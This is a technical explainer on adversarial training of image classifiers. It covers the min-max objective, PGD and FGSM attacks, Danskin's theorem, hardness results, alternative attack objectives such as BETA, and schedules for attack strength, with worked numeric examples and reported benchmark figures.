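# Adversarial training: what generated attacks contribute to robustness, and why the method is hard to scale

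## What adversarial training is and what happens in one training step

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model robust by training it on inputs built to make it fail. These inputs, usually called adversarial examples, are altered within stated limits so that the model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and most of the theory still comes from image classification.

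Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and changed the pixels very slightly until AlexNet labelled every photograph "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file and invisible to a person. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. When the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes of only about 0.06, computed against a particular network, made that network mislabel every digit.

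*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the first publications on the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and after them Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by editing the body of the e-mail. A linear filter adds up a weight for each feature of the message, so a sender who can guess the weights can add words typical of legitimate mail until the total drops below the threshold. A claim that a filter is robust means little unless it specifies which changes the sender may make. The early spam work could go as far as altering every character, as Serban and colleagues note, while the later literature would allow perhaps a few.

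### The perturbation set and the min-max formula

The perturbation set is the set of alterations that the attacker may make. For images, the usual choice lets every pixel move up or down by at most a fixed amount, epsilon ($\varepsilon$), which is called an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Other choices limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images ($\ell_2$) or the number of changed pixels ($\ell_0$), or permit small rotations and shifts. The result must also still be an image, so Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. The size of $\varepsilon$ must also be limited. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform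 grey, which no classifier can withstand.

Mądry and colleagues also wrote the goal of adversarial training in what became its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\,\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ an alteration and $\mathcal{S}$ the perturbation set. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The max, called the inner maximisation, finds the allowed alteration that raises the loss most at the current weights. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over pairs of inputs and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is approximated by a finite training set. The min over $\theta$, called the outer minimisation, changes the weights to reduce that average.

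Without the max, the objective is the same as in ordinary training. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes for an MIT course, conclude from this that adversarial examples should not be surprising. Ordinary training aims to lower the average loss on natural data, and that goal does not include an adversary.

Training succeeds if the formula's value is close to zero, because then almost no input has an allowed alteration that produces a wrong answer, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. This holds only for alterations inside $\mathcal{S}$, and only if training has found the actual maximum. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, call the exact maximum intractable in general for neural networks. Practitioners instead use the best alteration that some attack can find. Silva and Najafirad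 (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, stress that the guarantee then no longer holds, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example.

### One step of training

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. One example of this step comes from Mądry and colleagues' work on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

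The program draws a small random batch of labelled photographs, freezes the weights and runs the attack. Ordinary training uses backpropagation to compute how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The attack uses it to compute the same thing for each pixel, then shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point near each photograph and took seven such steps of 2 brightness levels, keeping every pixel within 8 levels of its original value. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The program then unfreezes the weights and updates them on the attacked photographs, using the original labels because the attack doesn't change what the photographs show. It then discards the attacked photographs. The updated weights have different weak points, so the program has to run the attack again the next time it uses the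 same originals.

The update treats the attacked photographs as fixed data, although different weights would have led the attack to produce different photographs. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this by showing that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient of the loss at the worst-case input. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because common building blocks have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues applied the rule anyway and saw the loss on attacked inputs fall steadily through training. Liang and colleagues caution that the choice of attack matters, because an alteration far from the worst one can produce a misleading update.

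### A linear classifier, where the worst case is exact

For one kind of model the inner maximisation needs no search at all. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, $w\cdot x+b$, and answers "positive" when the total is above zero. With labels $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, the quantity $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is the margin. It is positive when the classifier is right, and the usual losses fall as it rises, so the attacker's whole task is to push it down. Changing coordinate $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the margin by $y\,w_i\delta_i$. If no coordinate may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the most damage that coordinate can do is $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The coordinates do not interact, so the attacker takes the worst value at each:

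$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

A linear classifier has weights $w=(2,-1,0.5)$ and no constant term, and the input $x=(0.4,0.1,0.2)$ has the positive label. The margin is $0.8-0.1+0.1=0.8$. The absolute weights add up to 3.5, so changing each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by up to $3.5\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker lowers the first and third coordinates and raises the second, which gives $(0.3,0.2,0.1)$. The margin falls to 0.45, and the classifier is still right. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the attacked input is $(0.1,0.4,-0.1)$, the margin is $-0.25$, and the classifier is wrong. The prediction flips once $\varepsilon$ passes $0.8/3.5$, or about 0.23.

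In the same example, a weight update on the attacked input improves the worst-case margin more than an ordinary update does. Suppose the loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, and the learning rate is 1. One update on the input attacked at $\varepsilon=0.3$ moves $w$ to about $(2.06,-0.78,0.44)$. The margin on the unaltered input rises to 0.83, the sum of absolute weights shrinks to 3.28, and the worst-case margin improves from $-0.25$ to $-0.15$. An ordinary update on the unaltered input moves $w$ to about $(2.12,-0.97,0.56)$. This raises the margin on the unaltered input further, to 0.87, but the sum of absolute weights grows to 3.66 and the worst-case margin improves only to $-0.23$.

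An example with three coordinates understates the problem. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed that with $n$ coordinates and weights of average size $m$, the attacker can shift the sum by $\varepsilon mn$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only $\varepsilon$. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. When the digits were altered in the exact worst-case way at $\varepsilon=0.25$, it misclassified 99%.

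For this model, training on the worst case means minimising $\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|-y(w\cdot x+b))\big)$. (The version printed in the paper is correct only for the positive label.) Ordinary $L^1$ regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, whereas here the penalty is inside the loss and can fade once the margins are wide. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore think adversarial training is less pessimistic than $L^1$ regularisation. In their experiments with a neural network on handwritten digits, adversarial training at $\varepsilon=0.25$ worked well, but even an $L^1$ coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large and left the network with over 5% error on its training data.

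Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies the linear calculation to neural networks by treating the network as linear around the input. It moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel: $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta))$. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of digits altered by FGSM, and adversarial training on FGSM examples cut that error rate to 17.9%.

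To test whether random alterations of the same size would work as well as searched ones, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added at random to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM examples, so nearly all of the benefit of adversarial training came from the search. Random alterations help little because, as in the linear case, their effects on many coordinates mostly cancel in the sum, which leaves the training examples scarcely harder than the originals.

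### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack works. Goodfellow and colleagues do not use the term, but their figures of 89.4% and 17.9% are effectively attack success rates, since the networks misread only about 1% of unaltered digits. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation set, so the same results are robust accuracies of 10.6% and 82.1%.

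Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The network and the perturbation set are the same in all three measurements, but the stronger attacks search the set more effectively. Any single attack can therefore overestimate robust accuracy but cannot underestimate it. For this reason, image classifiers are commonly evaluated with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Robustness also tends to come with lower clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs, which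 on CIFAR-10 was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

### From 2013 to 2017

Adversarial training was first meant to improve ordinary test accuracy rather than robustness. Szegedy and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, and accuracy did improve. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it and mixed it into the training data. A small network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also attacked the outputs of the network's inner layers. They searched for adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, which was too slow for anything much larger.

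FGSM removed that obstacle in 2014 because it needs only one gradient computation per input, which is fast enough to generate new attacks for every batch. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on clean digits and the loss on attacked digits equally. Error on clean digits again fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But when the trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

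In 2015 Shaham and colleagues connected adversarial training to robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for solutions that still work on the worst data within a given set. Their algorithm drops the clean examples and alternates between changing the inputs to raise the loss and changing the weights to lower it, one step at a time. Each round needs two forward and backward passes through the network, so they expected training to take about twice as long as usual.

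Mądry and colleagues kept the min-max goal in 2017 but replaced FGSM's single uphill step with the several steps of PGD. They did so because, in their experiments, networks trained on FGSM examples at large $\varepsilon$ learned to handle those examples but showed no robustness to PGD. FGSM worked reasonably well at small $\varepsilon$, where the loss is often close enough to linear that both attacks find similar alterations. By Shaham and colleagues' count, training with seven PGD steps and one weight update takes eight passes, compared with one for ordinary training.

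These results led to the standard account of adversarial training. A model trained on weak attacks is robust only to weak attacks. Finding strong attacks takes a lot of computation, and training requires new ones at every step.

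## Setting up the inner maximisation, and why it is only approximated

For a linear classifier, the signs of the weights directly give the worst alteration. A neural network's loss is not linear in the input, so the gradient at the original photograph describes the loss only near that photograph. PGD therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, which works better than relying on the first gradient alone.

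### The PGD algorithm

Suppose the attacker may move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. A run of PGD on an input $x$ with label $y$ then goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, and move each pixel by a fixed step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project: if a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, return it to the nearest allowed value.
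4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until the run has taken $K$ steps, and use the final point for the weight update.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

Mądry and colleagues used only the sign of the gradient because this makes the step size easier to choose. Each pixel moves by exactly $\alpha$ at each step, whatever the gradient's size, so $K$ and $\alpha$ together determine how far it can move in a run. On CIFAR-10, their seven steps of 2 brightness levels can move a pixel 14 levels, and the allowed range is 16 levels wide. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon=0.3$.

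Projecting onto this perturbation set is trivial because each pixel can be projected separately. With a Euclidean limit, one can project first onto the valid pixel range and then onto the ball around the original. Liang and colleagues note that this at least yields an allowed image. For most other distance measures, including those meant to match human perception, there is no known formula for the projection, so ordinary PGD cannot run.

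A restart repeats the run from a new random point, and the attacker keeps the best result. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 93.2% under one run of 40 steps. This fell to 91.8% under one run of 100 steps, 90.4% under 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. The last attack took fifty times as many steps as the first. They did not use restarts in training because each image already gets a new random start every time it is used.

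Restarts help because a single run can end at a local maximum that is not the highest one. Suppose an input has one coordinate, which the attacker may change by any $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is $d^2+0.3d$. The loss is lowest at $d=-0.15$, and gradient steps move away from that point in whichever direction the run starts. With $\alpha=0.25$, a run from $-0.2$ goes to $-0.45$, $-0.7$ and $-0.95$, then oversteps to $-1.2$ and is projected back to $-1$, where the loss is 0.7. A run from 0 reaches $d=1$ in four steps, where the loss is 1.3. If the model errs whenever the loss exceeds 1, the first run misses an adversarial example. More steps would not help, because every small move from $-1$ back into the allowed range lowers the loss. A uniformly random start falls below $-0.15$ 42.5% of the time, but five independent starts all do so only 1.4% of the time.

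The loss cannot be plotted over an image's thousands of coordinates, so Mądry and colleagues sampled it. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of test images, until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different points, about as far from each other as random points in the perturbation set, and the loss dipped between them. But the final losses for any one image were nearly equal, with no outliers, so it hardly mattered which point a run reached. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

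This is good evidence that a PGD run usually gets close to what gradients can find, but a short run may still fall short, as the drop from 93.2% to 89.3% on MNIST suggests. Liang and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's component attacks for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs. The step at which each attack reached its best value varied widely from image to image and often came after the point where AutoAttack stops by default. Training attacks stop much earlier than that, and how many steps are worth running depends on the compute they require.

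### How hard the exact search is

No fast algorithm is likely to find the exact answer for every network. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether some input within $\varepsilon$ of a given input receives a different label is NP-complete. ReLU networks consist of additions, multiplications by constants and the function $\max(z,0)$. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and here the check is to run the network on the proposed input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

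The proof uses the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical operations. When $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, $\max(a+b-1,0)$ computes "a and b", $1-\max(1-a-b,0)$ computes "a or b", and $1-a$ computes "not a". Chaining these pieces together gives a network that computes any given logical formula. Finding an alteration that switches the output from false to true then means finding values that make the formula true, which is the classic NP-complete problem.

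Robust training is harder again. The attacker needs one bad input, while the trainer needs weights for which every allowed input is fine. A proposed set of weights is not quick to check either, because the check has to establish that no adversarial example exists. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding such weights is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even when the network has to be robust on only a single input. $\Sigma_2^P$ is the class of problems that would fall into NP if a device could answer any NP question in one step, and theorists conjecture that it is strictly harder than NP. The proof again uses a logical formula, with some of its variables as weights and the others as inputs. (A network with all its weights at zero gives every input the same label and is trivially robust, so the theorem includes a test of which weights count as valid.)

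These worst-case results rely on networks built to encode a formula, and Marro and Lombardi did not consider how likely such networks are to arise in natural settings. The theorems therefore don't show that the search is hard on an ordinary image classifier, but they do imply that no fast attack is exact on all networks unless P equals NP. The search can be easier for restricted kinds of model. An exact formula solves it for linear classifiers, and Marro and Lombardi cite a fast algorithm for one class of quadratic classifiers that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

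Their own measurements suggest that, on small networks, ordinary attacks come close to finding the nearest adversarial example. For small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, they computed the exact distance from an input to that example. A pool of seven standard attacks overestimated the distance by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average. Whether the gap stays this small on large networks is unknown, because computing the exact distance there is infeasible.

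Marro and Lombardi argue that the extra hardness of training also matters in practice, and that it helps explain why attackers so often break new defences. They point out that logic problems with the same "some weights, all inputs" structure are much harder in practice than plain satisfiability problems. I would rely on this analogy less than on the theorem, since adversarial training never aims for a perfect solution.

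### Updating the weights at the worst input

Danskin's theorem, which lets the program treat the attacked input as fixed during the weight update, has a more general form that also covers several equally bad inputs. Write $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)$ for the worst-case loss on one input. If the loss is smooth in the weights and they change in direction $h$, then $\phi$ changes at the rate

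$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta^*,y;\theta)$$

where $\delta^*$ runs over all the alterations that attain the maximum. When there is only one, this reduces to the rule that training uses. The worst alteration may shift a little as the weights change, but near a maximum such a shift has almost no effect on the loss. That is why the update may ignore it.

Mądry and colleagues dismiss the kinks in the network because training will practically never land exactly on one. The theorem leaves two other gaps.

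One problem is that an attack can stop short of the maximum, and training on the point it finds can then raise the worst-case loss. In the valley example, let the 0.3 be the model's only weight, so that the loss is $d^2+\theta d$ with $\theta=0.3$. The worst case is $d=1$, where the loss is $1+\theta$, so gradient descent there would lower $\theta$. If the attack gets stuck at $d=-1$, the loss is $1-\theta$, and gradient descent raises $\theta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $\theta$ becomes 0.4. The loss at $d=-1$ falls from 0.7 to 0.6, but the worst-case loss rises from 1.3 to 1.4.

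Mądry and colleagues addressed this problem by arguing that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller perturbation set, to which the theorem applies. This is correct in the example but helps little, because the model improves on one side of the valley and gets worse on the side that matters. Training still works here because it repeats the search. At $\theta=0.3$, a random start leads to the true maximum 57.5% of the time, so the average update points the right way, but with only 15% of the strength it would have with an exact search.

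The other gap remains even when the search is perfect. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any worst input lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The corollary can fail when several inputs are tied for worst. For example, a model might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the attacker two alterations, which produce losses of $a+2b$ and $a-2b$. The losses are equal at $b=0$, where the gradient of the first is $(1,2)$. A step of size $s$ against that gradient changes $a$ by $-s$ and $b$ by $-2s$. The first loss falls by $5s$, but the second rises by $3s$, and so does the maximum. A smaller learning rate reduces the rise but doesn't turn it into a fall.

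Danskin's formula gives the same answer, since for $h=-(1,2)$ the two products are $-5$ and $3$, and the formula takes the larger. The proof of the corollary shows only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and assumes that it falls in the opposite direction, but when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, it can rise in both directions.

Exact ties may be rare in a trained network, but a near-tie causes a similar problem. With $b=0.01$, the first loss alone is the maximum and the theorem holds, but any step larger than about 0.013 moves $b$ so far past zero that the maximum rises. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD ends at many distant points with almost equal losses. This is reassuring about the search, but it also suggests that near-ties are common. Their experiment did not measure how often the weight gradients at those points also conflict.

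As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several adversarial examples for each input. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi looks for the best weighted combination of these examples' gradients to approximate the steepest descent over all the tied worst inputs, of which there may be infinitely many. In the two-weight example, averaging $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ gives $(1,0)$, and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses by $s$.

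On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD did early in training, and training was more stable. The networks in this comparison had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using batch statistics. On networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Part of the reason may be that errors from ties cancel over successive updates. In the example, the first step leaves $b$ at $-2s$, which makes the second loss the larger one. A step against its gradient brings $b$ back to 0, and the maximum is then $2s$ lower than at the start.

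### When the highest loss is not an error

Even with an exact search and a correct update, training can miss adversarial examples, because the attack maximises the loss rather than the classification error. A gradient method can't use the error directly, because it is either 0 or 1 and almost everywhere a tiny change in the input doesn't change it. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

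The defender can safely minimise cross-entropy in place of the error. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, so pushing it towards zero pushes the error down as well. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker has no such guarantee, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error.

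In a problem with three classes, where the first is correct, suppose one alteration of the input gives the probabilities $(0.34, 0.33, 0.33)$. The model is still correct, although the cross-entropy is 1.08. Another alteration gives $(0.45, 0.55, 0)$, so the model wrongly predicts the second class, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first alteration and misses the adversarial example.

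This mistake can occur over a wider range of losses when there are more classes. With $K$ classes, a correct answer can have a cross-entropy of almost $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, while an error can have one barely above $\log 2$, or 0.69. With two classes, correct answers always fall below $\log 2$ and errors above it, so the mistake cannot occur.

Robey and colleagues also give an example of a linear classifier where an exact search for the highest cross-entropy misses a successful attack. The classifier gives an input $(x_1,x_2)$ the three class scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, and picks the class with the highest score. The original input $(0,-1)$ has scores $(1,0,0)$ and belongs to the first class. The attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest after a move straight up to $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are $(0.2,0,0)$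 and the classifier is still right. A diagonal move of the same length reaches about $(0.57,-0.43)$, where the scores are roughly $(0.43,-0.57,0.57)$ and the classifier wrongly chooses the third class. Cross-entropy is lower there, at 0.92 against 0.97, because the sideways part of the move raises the score of one wrong class and lowers the score of the other.

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to give the attacker and the weight update different objectives. The usual formula is a zero-sum game, in which one raises the same quantity that the other lowers. They keep cross-entropy for the weight update, but the attacker now maximises a margin, the score of one particular wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The attack runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the alteration with the largest margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, the alteration is an adversarial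 example, and if it is negative, none exists. In the three-class example above, the margins (as differences of log-probabilities) are $-0.03$ and $0.20$, so the attack now selects the alteration that causes an error.

This corrects the target of the search but doesn't make the search easier. Each margin is still a bumpy function of the input, so gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum. Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA (best targeted attack), and it also needs more computation than PGD. On CIFAR-10 it runs nine searches per image where PGD runs one, and on a task with a thousand classes it would run 999.

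Mianjy and Arora propose a related approach in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*. They flip the loss about the origin, which turns an upper bound on the error into a lower bound, and the attacker maximises this lower bound. They can then guarantee that the PGD attack converges for two-layer networks, though no one can guarantee this for deep networks in general.

Robey and colleagues compared BETA training with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, and the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. They attacked each trained network in five ways, and the fairest comparison uses the lowest of the five robust accuracies. With ten attack steps in training, PGD training reached 43.6% and BETA training 44.3% at the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data. By the end of training, PGD training had fallen to 39.5% through robust overfitting,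 a late fall in robust accuracy on test data, while BETA training had slipped only to 44.1%. BETA training also had slightly higher clean accuracy at the best checkpoint, 85.4% against 83.7%. Using twenty attack steps in BETA training raised robust accuracy to 45.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 82.1%.

So for someone who already saves the best checkpoint, the gain at ten steps is less than one percentage point, and the attack takes much more computation. Robey and colleagues conclude more broadly that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong attack objective. Their results fit that explanation, but they come from one dataset and one architecture.

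BETA looks more useful as a test. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers then available, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy and ran about five times as fast. Much of this performance probably comes from targeting each wrong class separately, which is not unique to BETA. AutoAttack includes a targeted version of PGD that does the same. When Robey and colleagues ran that component alone for 30 steps, it matched BETA on one of the nine classifiers and was very slightly stronger on the other eight.

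## Choosing how strong the training attack should be

If a model becomes only as robust as its training attack is strong, adding steps to PGD should raise robust accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect. They trained the same network, a Wide ResNet with 36 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels, and varied only the training attack. They tested every network with a mixture of AutoAttack and a long targeted attack.

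Each weight update takes one pass through the network per attack step, plus one more. The last column shows the gain in robust accuracy per pass added, both measured from the row above.

| Attack steps | Passes per weight update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain per extra pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 87.84% | 47.75% | |
| 4 | 5 | 87.98% | 47.91% | 0.08 points |
| 8 | 9 | 86.32% | 50.05% | 0.54 points |
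| 10 | 11 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 0.38 points |
| 16 | 17 | 85.90% | 51.31% | 0.09 points |

The paper's text reports a gain of 2.59 points from 4 to 8 steps, but the accuracies in its table differ by 2.14 points. Training with a one-step attack reached only 33.48% accuracy, and one-step attacks have other problems.

Stronger attacks produced more robust networks, but with sharply diminishing returns. The gain from 10 to 16 steps is hardly larger than the variation between training runs. The 10-step figure comes from ten runs, which varied by 0.23 points either way, while each of the other rows reports the better of two runs. A small gain is probably real, though, because the same change added 0.46 points with 500,000 additional training images. In 2023, Robey and colleagues also gained about a point by going from 10 to 20 steps with their BETA attack.

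The number of steps may not fully explain the result, because Gowal and colleagues also changed the step size. A pixel could move 10 brightness levels in total with 2 or 4 steps, about 14 with 8 steps, and about 18 with 10 steps. The allowed range is 16 levels wide, so ten steps was the first setting at which the attack could cross it from any starting point, and the gain per pass dropped right after that. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) found something similar in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They fixed the step size at a sixth of $\varepsilon$, so the attack could cross the range in twelve steps, and going from 10 to 40 steps made almost no difference to robustness.

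### Measuring how well the attack has converged

Ten steps may nearly solve the inner maximisation for one photograph and leave it half done for another. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a measure for each photograph, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). It treats the loss as linear around the attack's current point $x^t$ and computes how much more loss the attacker could gain by moving to the best allowed point. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss at $x^t$, and $x$ for the unaltered input,

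$$c(x^t)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,(x+\delta-x^t)\cdot g\;=\;\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|\;-\;(x^t-x)\cdot g$$

The first term on the right is the most an attack could gain on a linear loss with this gradient, as in the formula for linear classifiers. The second is the part of that gain that the current alteration already achieves. FOSC is never negative, and it is zero if the gradient has vanished or if every pixel is already as far in the gradient's direction as its range allows.

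A value of zero means that the attack can't use the gradient to raise the loss any further, but it may not have found the worst input. In the earlier example with the loss $d^2+0.3d$ on the range from $-1$ to $1$, the run that starts at $-0.2$ has a FOSC of 0.08 at first. FOSC then rises to 0.33 and falls to 0 when the run gets stuck at $-1$, where the loss is far below its maximum. FOSC is also 0 at $d=-0.15$, where the loss is lowest. Wang and colleagues prove that training converges if FOSC is small, but they assume that the loss has a single peak inside the perturbation set, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found many peaks using 100,000 random starts.

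In practice, FOSC still tracked attack strength well. Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test photographs with ten-step PGD and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC. The network was less accurate on groups with lower FOSC. FOSC also distinguished good training attacks from bad ones when the loss did not. When they varied the training attack's step size, the most robust networks had the lowest FOSC in the last epoch (pass through the training data), although all the networks had almost the same loss.

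### Weak attacks early, strong attacks late

FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 of a 120-epoch run than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that PGD solves the inner maximisation easily at the start, and suspected that the network was overfitting to these strong attacks. They tested the idea by using FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout, and PGD also converged better late in training. FOSC shrinks whenever the gradients do, so small gradients may explain the low early values, but that would not change the finding that starting with FGSM improved robustness. The standard account gives no reason to expect this improvement. Wang and colleagues conjecture that very hard adversarial examples keep the network from learning useful features if they come too early.

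They used this finding to schedule the strength of the attacks. At each PGD step, the program computes FOSC for every photograph and stops attacking those whose value has fallen below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and decreases to zero by epoch 100, so the attacks get stronger during training. On a small eight-layer network, this raised the lowest robust accuracy across four test attacks from 36.3% to 37.3%, and clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2%. On a Wide ResNet, the lowest robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

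These gains are modest, and the tests predate AutoAttack. The Wide ResNet's baseline figures are identical to those Mądry and colleagues had published, so differences in set-up could explain part of the improvement. An older schedule, which starts without adversarial examples and then increases the number of PGD steps, did worse than plain PGD under the strongest test attack on both networks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor control, because attacks with the same number of steps varied widely in FOSC.

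In *Amata*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) nevertheless returned to setting the attack's strength by its number of steps, mainly to save computation. Their schedule increases the number of steps linearly from $K_{\min}$ to $K_{\max}$ during training and sets the step size to a constant divided by the current number of steps. The total distance a pixel can move therefore stays the same, while the attack goes from a few coarse steps to many fine ones. With 2 steps at the start and 10 at the end, each weight update takes about 7 passes on average, instead of the 11 needed when every attack uses 10 steps.

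Ye and colleagues report similar or better robustness in a third to a half of the usual training time. A linear schedule averages at least half of its final number of steps, so saving that much time also requires either a shorter run or fewer final steps than the baseline uses. Ye and colleagues also plotted the loss around a training photograph at two points in a run. By epoch 10, two-step PGD could no longer find a strong adversarial example near that photograph, which is a reason to add steps as training continues.

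Friendly adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, runs PGD but stops as soon as the model gets the photograph wrong, or a small fixed number of steps later. For the linear classifier from the first section, with weights $(2,-1,0.5)$ and a margin of 0.8, a PGD step that changes every coordinate by 0.05 lowers the margin by 0.175. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, ordinary PGD takes six steps and brings the margin to $-0.25$. The friendly version can stop after five, when the classifier first errs and the margin is $-0.075$.

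The weight update then uses an input that the model barely misclassifies, not the worst one available. This deliberately leaves the inner maximisation unsolved, so a low training loss no longer guarantees a low loss on the worst inputs. But the early updates don't have to fit extreme inputs, and the program saves attack steps on every photograph that the model quickly misclassifies. As the model improves, it takes more steps to fool, so the attack grows stronger without a preset schedule.

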